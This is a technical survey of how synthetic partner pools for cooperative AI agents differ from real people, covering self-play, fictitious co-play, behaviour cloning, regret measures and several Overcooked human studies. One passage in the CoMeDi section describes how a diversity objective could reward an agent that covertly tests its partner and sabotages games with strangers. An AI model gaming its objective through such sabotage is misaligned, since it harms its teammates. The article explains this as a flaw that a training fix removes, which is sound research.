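# What synthetic partner populations miss about real humans in cooperative AI training

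## Synthetic partners and how their distance from people is measured

Cooperative AI training is the branch of machine learning that produces agents meant to share a task with someone else, such as a second cook in a video-game kitchen, a partner at cards, a car in traffic, or a party to a negotiation. Agent and partner usually receive the same score, so the agent does well only if the pair does. Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a task repeatedly and shifts its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) towards whatever earned more reward. In nearly all of these practice games, the partner is another program that stands in for a person, called a synthetic partner. The set of partners that a training run draws from is called the partner pool.

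People cannot play enough games to train these agents. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained agents on a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Each agent trained for a billion steps of the game. People played it at 300 steps a minute, so one person acting as the partner would have had to play for more than six years without a break. Researchers collect far less human play than that. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), who built this version of the game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, had about 18,000 steps of human play for each kitchen layout, while their population-based agents trained for 5 to 11 million steps each.

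### How researchers make the partners

In self-play, the simplest method, an agent trains with copies of itself. Training aims to maximise the pair's joint score, and nothing in that goal favours a policy that a stranger could follow. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without communicating, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 point every time with its own copy. An agent from a separate run has most likely settled on another, and two strangers picking at random among the nine can expect only 0.11 points. Strangers would do best to pull the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, but self-play agents never choose it. The lever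 a self-play pair settles on is a convention, a shared rule that works because both partners follow it.

Population-based training keeps several agents, trains them in pairs, and periodically replaces the worst performer with an altered copy of the best. Carroll and colleagues used a population of three and altered the copies by changing learning settings such as the learning rate. Strouse and colleagues point out that agents that train together for a common reward drift towards the same way of playing, which limits the variety in the population.

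Training several self-play agents in separate runs avoids that drift, and saving checkpoints from the start, middle and end of each run gives the pool unskilled partners as well as expert ones. Strouse and colleagues built their method, fictitious co-play, on such a pool. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) still takes this approach, with a pool of sixteen self-play partners, a training term that encourages them to play in different styles, and intermediate checkpoints for the weaker players.

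A designer can also write the partner's rules by hand or supply them as a program. The partners in *PopGen* (2026) are executable code, which takes almost no compute to run during training. Scripts are also easy to inspect.

The remaining two methods start from records of people. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to fit a model that predicts the action a person took in each recorded situation. In Carroll and colleagues' version, a small network receives a 64-number description of the kitchen and returns a probability for each of six actions. The method is weak in situations missing from the records. Their clones sometimes walked into each other indefinitely, so the researchers added a rule that forces a random action after three steps in the same spot. They also split the records in half and fitted a set of clones to each, using one set as training partners and the other as a human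 proxy, a model that stands in for people when the agent is tested.

Human-regularised reinforcement learning tries to make a clone sturdier without losing its human style. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, used it to build stand-ins for human players of the card game Hanabi. They first fit a clone, then continue training it in self-play while minimising

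$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{clone} \,\|\, \text{new policy}),$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the clone's. With $\lambda$ at 0 the method is self-play from a human starting point, and with $\lambda$ at 1 only closeness to the clone counts.

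### The training problem, and how a person changes it

Once the pool $D$ exists, training has the same form whatever the pool contains. The designer looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim D}\,[\,J(\pi, p)\,],$$

where $p$ is a partner drawn from the pool and $J(\pi, p)$ is the expected joint score of one episode, that is, one game from start to finish. The solution is the best response to the pool. Most methods draw partners with equal probability, while *PopGen* draws more often those with whom the agent scores badly.

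Training on this objective may not produce an agent that adapts well to its partners, even though an agent that can tell them apart should outscore one that cannot. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) built a small signalling game to show this in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. One player sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it with a letter from A to D. The other either guesses the number, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong, or passes for no points, and then learns the true number. A game has sixteen rounds, and each self-play pair invents its own code. A good guesser would work out the code in the early rounds and then use it. As the pool of partners grew, the single best-response agent instead settled into one general policy that adapted poorly.

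Most pools of this kind consist of fixed partners, whose policies do not change between episodes. A fixed partner may still respond to events within an episode. Dizdarević and colleagues stress that their Hanabi stand-ins have frozen network weights but take the whole history of the current game as input, including the other player's moves, so an unexpected move changes what they do next. A learning partner's policy changes with experience of the game or of its teammate, so it can start the next game differently because of the last one, which a fixed partner cannot do.

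People are learning partners, and the objective above has no place for that. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, write down one that does. In episode $i$ the partner follows a hidden strategy $z^i$. Afterwards it moves to a new one,

$$z^{i+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i),$$

where $\tau^i$ is the record of what happened in episode $i$, and the agent's goal becomes the discounted sum of its rewards over all episodes. Their example is a self-driving car that has to slow the traffic behind it before roadworks. The car brakes and the driver behind brakes too. If the braking had no visible reason, though, the driver remembers, and at the next meeting overtakes. The first episode went perfectly and spoiled the second. An objective that counts one episode at a time gives that loss no weight, and a pool of fixed partners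 could never have produced it. With people, the distribution of partners in later episodes is partly the agent's own doing.

Self-play copies and population members change while the agent trains, but they are a poor substitute for a person who is learning. They change by the same updates as the agent and towards the same private conventions, whereas a person starts from a different point and learns in some other way. Designers also cannot prepare an agent for every possible learner. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with all adaptive partners in a repeated matrix game, where both players choose actions simultaneously in each round and a table gives their payoffs. This is true even when some fixed strategy would have secured the partner's cooperation.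 Anyone who trains an agent with learning partners therefore has to assume something about how partners learn, and that assumption may be wrong about people.

### Testing with other artificial partners

Researchers test an agent in cross-play, with artificial partners it did not train with, before, and often instead of, testing it with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, in which a team trains the same method several times from different random seeds and pairs every agent with every other. The self-play–cross-play gap is the average score of agents paired with their training partners minus the average score of agents paired with partners from other runs. A large gap means that the agents rely on private conventions. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) reports a very large gap in an Overcooked variant with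 three recipes. Agents succeeded in every game with their training partners and in 18.75% of games with partners from other runs. Some pairs failed even though both agents had settled on the same recipe.

Cross-play is the standard measure of zero-shot coordination, a term that now often covers any cooperation with a new partner without earlier joint practice. Hu and colleagues used the term for a narrower case, in which independent designers agree on a learning method and train their agents separately, and the agents must then work together, as cars from different manufacturers would. For that case, it seems sound to test cross-play between agents that differ only in random seed. Wolski and colleagues varied the code of one method, Other-Play, as well as the seed, and the average scores in a cooperative card game hardly differed (4.89 within one implementation, 4.85 across implementations).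 But a small gap among agents that share a training method doesn't show how well any of them would work with a person, because people don't learn by that method.

### Score drop and regret with people

Self-play produced agents that beat experts at Go and other competitive games without training with a human. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why this success might not carry over to cooperation. In both, the agent moves left or right, and then the person does.

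In the competitive game, the person wants the agent's payoff to be low. The agent goes right, where the person's best reply would leave it with 3, but the person errs and the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff game, both receive the same amount. The agent goes left because the best outcome in the tree, 8, is there if the person plays along, but the person errs and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree. Against an opponent, the agent's planned value is the least it can get, since any reply other than the best one leaves it with as much or more. With a partner, the planned value is the most it can get, so the person's errors can lower the payoff but not raise it.

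The fall from 8 to 1 is a score drop: the agent's score with its training partners minus its score with people. It is easy to compute, and on its own it does not show bad coordination. People may simply be slower or less practised than the training partners, in which case any agent would score less with them. The quantity that isolates the agent's share is regret with people, the best score any agent could reach with the same people minus the score this agent reached. The two are linked by an identity:

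$$\text{score drop} = (\text{training score} - \text{best score possible with these people}) + \text{regret}.$$

Suppose the right-hand branch of the common-payoff tree would have yielded 3 points with this error-prone person. An agent with a more accurate idea of the person would have chosen that branch and scored 2 points more. So 2 points of the 7-point drop are regret, and no agent could have avoided losing the other 5.

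Ranking agents by score drop can put them in the wrong order. Suppose one agent scores 200 with its training partners and 120 with people, while another scores 140 and 110. The second agent's score drops by only 30 points, compared with 80 for the first, but the first is the better teammate for people by 10 points, and its regret is lower by the same amount. This problem arises in practice because training scores depend on which partners are in the pool. Strouse and colleagues warn against comparing their agents' training scores because some of the agents trained partly with partners that had not yet learned anything.

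Regret is harder to measure. In simulation, Carroll and colleagues could estimate it by training a "gold standard" agent directly with the human proxy used in the test. That agent scored lower than self-play agents do with their own copies, which the researchers attributed to the proxy's imperfect play, so part of the drop in the self-play agents' scores with the proxy was unavoidable. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to a set of artificial test partners. It compares the agent with an approximate best response to those partners, because a plain average score ignores how much the partners differ in ability. Nobody can do this with real people because training the best response would take millions of steps of human play, which is also why researchers turned to synthetic partners. Studies with people can only put a lower bound on regret. If another agent does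 better with comparable players, the first agent's regret is at least the difference.

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) defines regret partner by partner and gives a case where no agent can bring it to zero. Two players each fetch one of two objects, once, and succeed only if they fetch different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. An agent that knew which partner it had would always succeed, but one that doesn't know must sometimes fail with at least one of them, so some regret towards individual partners is unavoidable. When partners learn, the best possible score has to be calculated starting from people as they were before they met the agent. If regret were measured only in the fifth game, an agent that had already taught its partner to avoid it could show none.

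### Three ways a pool can fail

A pool may lack behaviours that people show. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from an Overcooked kitchen that offers both onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so partners trained for the game's reward cook only onion soup. A person who dislikes onions picks up tomatoes anyway, and the agent, which has never trained with such a partner, spoils the soup. Most of the field has worked on this failure. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) cites many methods that build diverse populations to cover what new human players might do.

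A varied pool may still contain no partners that learn. Biswas and colleagues tested five existing methods, all designed to adapt to their partners, in the three-recipe kitchen. The agents succeeded about 95% of the time with partners that always kept to one recipe, but only 35% to 56% of the time with simulated partners that adjusted to the agent. In the latter pairings, each side tended to wait for the other to commit. Because these adaptive partners were trained networks, the experiment shows that a partner's responsiveness can reduce an agent's success, but not how much human responsiveness does so.

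Finally, a pool may lack a channel that people use, such as timing, implied meaning or talk. Carroll and colleagues mention agents trained together at Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from others. The agents came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would guess. People have their own expectations about what a hint implies, and an agent has no reason to learn them if its training partners don't share them. In the lever game, Hu and colleagues go further and explicitly exclude shared associations, such as those that let two friends who lose each other in New York meet at a place that stands out to both.

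Adding more partners of the same kind helps only with missing behaviours. If the partners are fixed or lack language, adding more of them does not produce partners that learn or talk. Fixing one omission can also leave the others in place. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) builds perceptual and physiological limits into its partners, which adds human timing to the pool, but by design these partners have little awareness of what their teammate is doing. The paper limits its aim to first encounters because people adapt to their partners over time. Its cross-play test used only artificial partners.

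## The 2019 Overcooked experiment with self-play agents and people

Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained only with other agents to one trained with a model of human play. They tested the agents first with a human proxy and then with 60 people. Their version of Overcooked became a standard test. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, researchers have written more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in this game.

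### The game and its five kitchens

Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 timesteps, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and a test game lasts 400 timesteps. At each timestep, a player moves in one of four directions, stays still or "interacts", which means using whatever is in front of them, such as a pot or a pile of onions.

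Each of the five layouts makes cooperation hard in a different way. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other. In Coordination Ring, they have to travel between opposite corners of a loop without blocking each other. Forced Coordination separates them and divides the supplies so that neither can deliver a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks can easily miss the best method, which is to pass onions across a central counter instead of carrying them around it.

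In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, one cook has the shorter route for filling pots and the other has the shorter route for serving. If one soup is ready and another pot needs an onion, the cook closer to the onions should fetch one while the other serves. But if the first cook is a person standing beside the dishes, they may well pick one up to serve the soup. An agent that models the person as a perfect player predicts that they will turn back for the onion, so it keeps walking towards a dish of its own.

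### How the researchers modelled human play

The researchers recruited pairs of people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and recorded games of about 1,200 timesteps. They discarded incomplete games and games in which the pair scored below roughly what one person could score alone, such as 220 points in Cramped Room or 150 in Coordination Ring. About 16 games per layout remained, from 12 in Forced Coordination to 17 in Asymmetric Advantages.

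The researchers randomly split these games in half, using one half to train the clone that served as a training partner and the other to train the human proxy. They picked one of five versions of each by hand. They chose a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training clone because they expected a clone to play somewhat worse than the person it imitates. As far as they could tell, the rule that freed a stuck clone with a random action didn't otherwise change how the models played.

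In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most clones paired with themselves scored about as well as an average person. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The clones also showed a narrower range of behavior than the people they imitated. The records used to train them excluded the weakest pairs, and the network received only the current state of the kitchen. Without any memory of its partner's earlier actions, a clone could respond to an agent standing in its way but could not learn that the agent always stood there.

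The human-aware agent, as I will call it, learns through reinforcement learning to respond well to the clone, which is treated as part of the game environment.

An agent trained with a competent clone from the start often let the clone do all the work and never learned to play well. In every layout except Forced Coordination, the researchers therefore began training with self-play and gradually switched to the clone.

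### Scores with the human proxy

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with their own kind. With the human proxy, they scored lower than the human-aware agent and struggled to match even a clone used directly as the agent. Yan, Guo and colleagues later ran the same kind of test in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023). Averaged across the five layouts, self-play agents earned 65.8 points a game with cloned human proxies and population-trained agents earned 66.8, or little more than three soups.

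Agents could score low with the proxy simply because the proxy plays poorly. Comparing their scores with those of the gold standard agent, which Carroll and colleagues trained with the proxy itself, shows how much of the drop this explains. The self-play agents scored far below the gold standard, so the proxy's weak play did not account for the whole drop, and the rest was miscoordination. The human-aware agent also fell short of the gold standard, because the clone it trained with differed from the proxy. The shortfall with real people would probably be larger, since the clone and the proxy were built with the same method from the same set of games.

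The comparison is approximate because reinforcement learning doesn't always find the best policy. From one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, a self-play agent paired with the proxy outscored two self-play agents. The researchers suggest that the proxy's role there was hard to learn by reinforcement learning.

The researchers also tested planners, programs that search for good sequences of moves, in the two layouts where the computation was feasible. One planner computed a near-optimal joint plan, took one step, and then replanned based on its partner's move. It outscored the self-play agents when paired with itself but fell far below the gold standard when paired with the proxy. Much of the loss seemed to come from its assumption of perfectly efficient movement, since people play much more slowly. Another planner did well when it used the exact proxy as its model of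 the partner. When it used the training clone instead, it often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game, partly because the researchers had removed all randomness from the players to make planning computationally feasible. An approximate human model can therefore be of little use to a planner, even though it helped the agent trained by reinforcement learning.

### The same comparison with 60 people

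For the user study, the researchers recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts in a fixed order with only one type of agent (self-play, population-trained or human-aware). The human-aware agent scored higher than both others in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two.

An analysis of variance, which compares differences between groups with the spread inside them, found a significant effect of agent type on score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, people scored higher with the human-aware agent than with the self-play agent (p = .01) or the population-trained agent (p < .01). In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one starting position of Asymmetric Advantages, people also scored higher with the human-aware agent than pairs of people had scored together.

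The test pools all five layouts, so it supports an overall advantage but not an advantage in each layout. In the peer reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer noted that the error bars overlapped in all but two layouts. Another asked whether playing the layouts in a fixed order had caused learning effects. Practice should not favour one type of agent, since everyone followed the same order, but it does make the layouts harder to compare with each other. By the fifth layout, each person had also had four games to get used to one type of agent.

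The result depends partly on which games are counted. The participants knew that their partner was an AI, and in many games they made little effort to cook and instead watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find out what would break it. The researchers removed these games along with the broken ones: 15 with the population-trained agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the human-aware agent. When they put the uncooperative games back, the effect of agent type shrank to F(2,250) = 4.10 and the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). The paper again reports p < .01 for this F value, but with those degrees of freedom p is about .02.

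It was reasonable to exclude these games from a test of cooperation. But an agent will also meet people who try things to see how it responds, and the clones had learned from pairs who were trying to score.

### Why the advantage shrank with people

The human-aware agent outperformed the self-play agents by less with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that people learned to work well with whichever agent they had, which the proxy could not do. That would help the self-play agents most, because they were the hardest to adapt to at first. If the guess is right, tests with the proxy understated how well self-play agents do with people, and some of the miscoordination measured in simulation would disappear as the person learned.

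The study reports average scores for whole games, so it cannot show this learning. Later experiments measured it over repeated games. The smaller lead has other plausible explanations. The training clone resembled the proxy more closely than it resembled a real person, and it was a very poor model of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the layouts where the clones played badly. The agents also differed between the two tests, because the researchers improved the training settings and updated the simulation results after the user study but did not repeat the study with people. The leads in simulation and in the user study are therefore not strictly comparable in size.

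*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans* reused the 2019 clones as human proxies to test its own method in three layouts. The method brought only marginal improvements, which the paper attributes to the clones' limited capacity to represent human play.

### What went wrong in the kitchens

The researchers based their explanation of the failures on watching games, and they call it speculation. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for a soup from the top pot while the person filled the bottom one. The human-aware agent used either pot, depending on the situation.

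In Coordination Ring, self-play and population-trained agents usually relied on traffic going one way round for a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the person and the agent kept colliding until the person gave way. The human-aware agent was more flexible. It took the shorter path when carrying a dish to collect a soup, whichever way the person was going, but tended to follow the person's choice of direction when carrying onions.

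In Cramped Room, an agent holding a soup always went right and then down to deliver it, even when a person was blocking the top right corner. Going down first would have avoided the person but taken one extra action. People learned to keep out of that corner. The human-aware agent could not learn to rely on people adjusting this way, because the clone it trained with never did.

One measurement supports the idea that the self-play agents had learned to play with partners who don't act like people. The researchers used each model to predict what people did in the recorded games with agents. The self-play and population-trained policies predicted people's actions poorly, while the clones predicted them fairly well. This shows that the clones behaved more like people, but it doesn't show that this similarity made the human-aware agent a better teammate.

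### Did the clone help only because it was noisy?

A clone plays more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it encounters more varied situations and may learn to cope with them, whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should also make agents more robust, yet agents trained that way failed in similar ways. Planners can handle any situation by design, but they still did badly when they had the wrong model of their partner.

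Neither reply rules out the explanation. The population had only three members, which trained together and may have varied little. The planner results do show that coping with unfamiliar situations isn't enough when the agent overestimates its partner's speed. But the planner that used the training clone also did badly, so these results support using an exact model of the partner, not the kind of rough human model that helped in the main experiment. A direct test would compare the clone with a partner that is equally random but not human-like. A NeurIPS reviewer mentions an added comparison with a "noisy optimality" model, in which the person plays well but makes occasional errors, but the published paper does not report it.

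Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) give the explanation some support in *OvercookedV2*. When they played with the agents that Carroll's team had put online, even the human-aware one got stuck in Cramped Room if a person left dishes on several counters. Some agents stood in a corner, and others kept picking up the same onion and putting it down. The agents could do every step needed to make a soup, which suggested that the unfamiliar arrangement caused the failures.

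To test this, the researchers trained ten self-play agents in the usual way and ten more that started games from a wide range of states. They collected these states by pairing the agents with one another and saving every tenth one, but each agent still trained only with a copy of itself. The table gives agents' average scores when paired with their own copies and with agents from other runs.

| Layout | Usual start: own copy | Usual start: other runs | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: other runs |
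|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Training from varied starts more than doubled the cross-play score in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, without any human data. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the trouble in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations, not incompatible conventions. But they tested only artificial partners, and agents from different training runs can share a habit that people don't have. In the table, self-play agents from different runs worked together perfectly in Asymmetric Advantages, yet in that kitchen the 2019 agents waited at one pot while people filled the other.

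Yan and colleagues came closer to testing noise itself. Their agent trains with a partner that mixes a copy of the agent, $\pi_e$, with a policy that picks actions at random, $\pi_r$:

$$\pi_p = \varepsilon\,\pi_r + (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_e.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, half the weight is on random actions. The agent averaged 114.1 points with cloned human proxies, against 65.8 for plain self-play. It also had a component that predicted the partner's next action, so the gain can't all be attributed to noise. Noise without that component beat plain self-play in four of the five layouts, but only with artificial partners. A useful training partner also has to be competent. Noise did worse than plain self-play in Forced Coordination, where a partner acting too randomly leaves the agent with few successful deliveries to learn from. In Coordination Ring, scores with the proxy rose as $\varepsilon$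 increased to 0.5 and then fell.

In their 2019 paper, Carroll and colleagues conceded that training across enough situations might recover most of the lost performance, and proposed training one agent on arbitrary kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tried a similar approach, training an agent by self-play on a vast range of generated layouts that excluded the original five. The agent was tested with 80 people, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. It outscored ordinary self-play agents that had trained on those two kitchens, which supports what Carroll and colleagues had suggested. An agent trained with a noisy partner scored higher still, but people collided less with the many-kitchens agent and rated it more adaptable.

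These later results make it hard to credit the 2019 advantage to human likeness alone. But they do not show that noise or varied kitchens can fully replace a human model, because none of the three studies ran the same test with people on an agent trained with a human clone. Adding varied partners to varied kitchens may help further. In a test with 73 people in the same two kitchens, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* found that an agent trained with varied partners and kitchens scored higher than one trained by self-play on varied kitchens alone, although the first agent had also learned to predict the next state of the game.

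## Whether more varied partner pools close the gap in Overcooked

The 2019 agent that trained with a model of human play needed recorded human games to build that model. Its advantage may have come partly from the unfamiliar situations the model created. If so, a varied pool of artificial partners might work as well without any recordings. Strouse and colleagues tested this in 2021 with fictitious co-play, and most later methods change which partners go into the pool.

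### Fictitious co-play and differences in skill

In the first stage of fictitious co-play, the researchers trained 32 self-play agents in separate runs that differed only in their random seed. Agents from separate runs settle on different conventions, such as which side to pass on when two cooks meet. From each run, the researchers saved the untrained network, the version that had reached half its final score, and the finished agent. This gave them 96 partners.

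In the second stage, they froze these partners and trained a new agent as a best response to all of them, pairing it with a randomly chosen partner in each game. The new agent had a memory of the game so far, so it could adjust as the partner's habits became visible.

The checkpoints imitate differences in skill because a self-play agent learns the task gradually. A half-trained agent makes soup slowly and with mistakes, so an agent that trains with it has to deal with half-filled pots and badly timed moves. These partners need no extra training, since every run passes through the weaker stages. They are still a rough imitation of weaker people, because an untrained network doesn't start with a human beginner's understanding that the aim is to make soup.

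In simulation, adding earlier checkpoints of each partner to the training pool made a large difference. When paired with a human proxy, an agent trained with all three versions of each partner helped deliver 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained only with finished partners. With an untrained partner, the pairs delivered 8.6 and 1.0 soups, respectively. Giving the finished partners different network designs raised the score with the proxy from 4.7 to 7.0, but made no improvement when the pool already included the checkpoints.

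Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person played 20 one-minute games in the five standard kitchens, with agents and kitchens in random order. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Everyone played with every type of agent, so differences between groups of people could not explain the result, as they might have in the 2019 study.

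Averaged across the kitchens, people delivered more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model cloned from human play (p < .001 for each comparison). No other agent did better in any single kitchen. Removing the checkpoints lowered the score with people too (p < .001). People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others. They scored about the same with the clone-trained and population-trained agents but preferred the clone-trained one (p = .003), so preference did not depend only on score.

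The new agent also used both pots almost equally in two-pot kitchens, as people did. The other agents strongly favoured one pot, a habit that had hurt the 2019 self-play agents.

### Preferences that the game does not reward

A half-trained partner is bad at making the soup with the highest reward, but its training never gives it a reason to make a different soup. Strouse and colleagues acknowledged that their method might produce poor partners if the game's reward did not match how people approach the task. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* tested this concern in the tomato kitchen described earlier, where a fictitious co-play agent spoils a person's tomato soup by adding onions, the only ingredient its training partners used.

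The paper's remedy, hidden-utility self-play, gives some training partners a private reward,

$$R_w = \sum_k w_k \phi_k,$$

where each $\phi_k$ records an event, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weights $w_k$ are drawn at random. The partner learns to maximise this private reward while its teammate learns to maximise the game score. One set of weights may produce a partner that fetches only tomatoes, and another a partner that leaves dishes all over the counters.

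The researchers kept the partners that differed most in how often they caused each event, and used them for half of a pool of 36. The other half came from maximum-entropy population training, a variant of fictitious co-play that adds a training bonus for making the population's actions less predictable as a whole.

The paper proves that for any policy that depends only on the current state of the game, there is a private reward under which a partner could settle on it. So private rewards can in principle represent any fixed preference. The proof does not cover people who change as they play, or guarantee that random weights on a hand-picked list of events will match a particular person's preference.

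With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the hidden-utility agent scored 278 points, while the next-best method scored 23 and fictitious co-play scored 16. A person is unlikely to be so single-minded. The study with people split 60 volunteers into five groups, one per kitchen. They first played freely and ranked the agents, preferring the hidden-utility agent by a clear margin, and then tried to score as highly as possible.

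When volunteers in the tomato kitchen were playing for points, the hidden-utility agent correctly added to a pot that already held tomatoes 1.41 times per game on average. No other agent ever did so. It also spoiled such pots less often, 0.21 times per game compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others. With people who preferred onions, it scored 340 points, slightly below the 344 for fictitious co-play. In a kitchen with three pots, it scored 383 points while the others scored 317 to 324, and it used the middle pot much more than the others, which tended not to use it. But in two of the three onion-only kitchens, all methods scored about the same. Training with partners that have private preferences seems to help mainly where there are several reasonable ways to play, though about a dozen people per kitchen is a small sample.

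### Conventions that do not fit together

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to another common way of adding variety, which is to reward partners for acting differently in the same situation. Two cooks who take different routes to the same pot would count as very different, although either could replace the other without disturbing a teammate. Their method, CoMeDi, looks instead for conventions that fail when combined. It adds them to the pool one at a time, training each new convention $\pi_n$ to minimise

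$$-J(\pi_n,\pi_n) + \alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*) - \beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the earlier convention that works best with the new one. The first term rewards the policy for scoring high when paired with a copy of itself, and the second penalises it for scoring high when paired with $\pi^*$.

These two terms alone would reward sabotage. A cook could start by putting a plate in an odd place to test whether its partner is a copy of itself. If the partner picks up the plate, as a copy would, they cook normally. If the partner leaves it there, as a stranger would, the cook ruins the game. The pair's low score with strangers then makes its way of cooking look new, even though it may be the same as an earlier pair's.

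The third term, called mixed-play, removes the advantage of doing this. The game opens with a random mixture of moves from play with the policy's own copy and play with $\pi^*$. At an unannounced moment, the policy is paired with its own copy for the rest of the game and has to score well from the current position. A cook that gives up because nobody moved the plate now loses points. In a small test game, two players on a line try to land on the same spot, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off the line in 16% of games with the other convention. With mixed-play, this never happened.

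Sarkar and colleagues tested four agents with 25 people and report detailed results for the Coordination Ring kitchen, where the CoMeDi agent averaged 3.68 points. An agent trained by the same method without mixed-play averaged 2.48, one whose training partners were rewarded for acting differently from each other averaged 2.24, and a self-play agent averaged 2.08. People paired with an expert human averaged 3.25, significantly less than with CoMeDi (p = .045). The user study did not include fictitious co-play, so it does not show whether partners with incompatible conventions are more useful in training than partners with different skill levels.

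The researchers also compared people's games with the pool's eight conventions. For 20 of the 25 people, the most common match was the first convention, which is the ordinary self-play policy. Three of the eight were almost never the best match. A pool designed for incompatibility can therefore contain much that people don't do, although the agent's own moves also helped create the situations the researchers classified. Variety was still useful, because nobody kept to one convention throughout.

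### Whether recorded human games still help

Fictitious co-play's win over the clone-trained agent suggested that human recordings were unnecessary. But in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that human data worked better, especially in complex kitchens. They also introduced GAMMA, a way of making partners that can learn from artificial players, people or both.

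GAMMA trains a generative model, which learns from examples and then produces new ones. One part of the model, the encoder, compresses the record of a game into 16 numbers, $z$, that summarise how a player behaved. The other part, the decoder, uses $z$ and the game so far to predict the player's next action. The two parts train together to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \text{game so far}) + \beta D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{game}) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

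The first term is small when the model predicts the recorded actions well. The second keeps the summaries close to a standard normal distribution, so a randomly drawn $z$ usually corresponds to a plausible player. Each draw gives the agent a new training partner, whose style may lie between those of the recorded players.

To make the partners behave more like humans, the researchers took a model trained on a maximum-entropy population and adjusted it with a small set of human games. They then sampled values of $z$ near the average for those games.

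The study tested nine agents with 80 people in one-minute games. The games used two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a new version of it that allows both onion and tomato soup, so a wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. The table gives the average scores with people. "Direct" means the agent trained with the pool itself or, for human games, with a clone.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit: direct | Counter Circuit: generated | Two-soup kitchen: direct | Two-soup kitchen: generated |
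|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fictitious co-play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human games | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum-entropy population and human games | – | 91 | – | 93 |

The clearest conflict with the 2021 study is in Counter Circuit, where the clone-trained agent scored twice as much as fictitious co-play. In the 2021 study, fictitious co-play did at least as well as every other agent in every kitchen. The two studies differed in several ways that could have changed the ranking.

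| | Strouse and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchens in the human study | Five standard kitchens | Counter Circuit and the two-soup kitchen |
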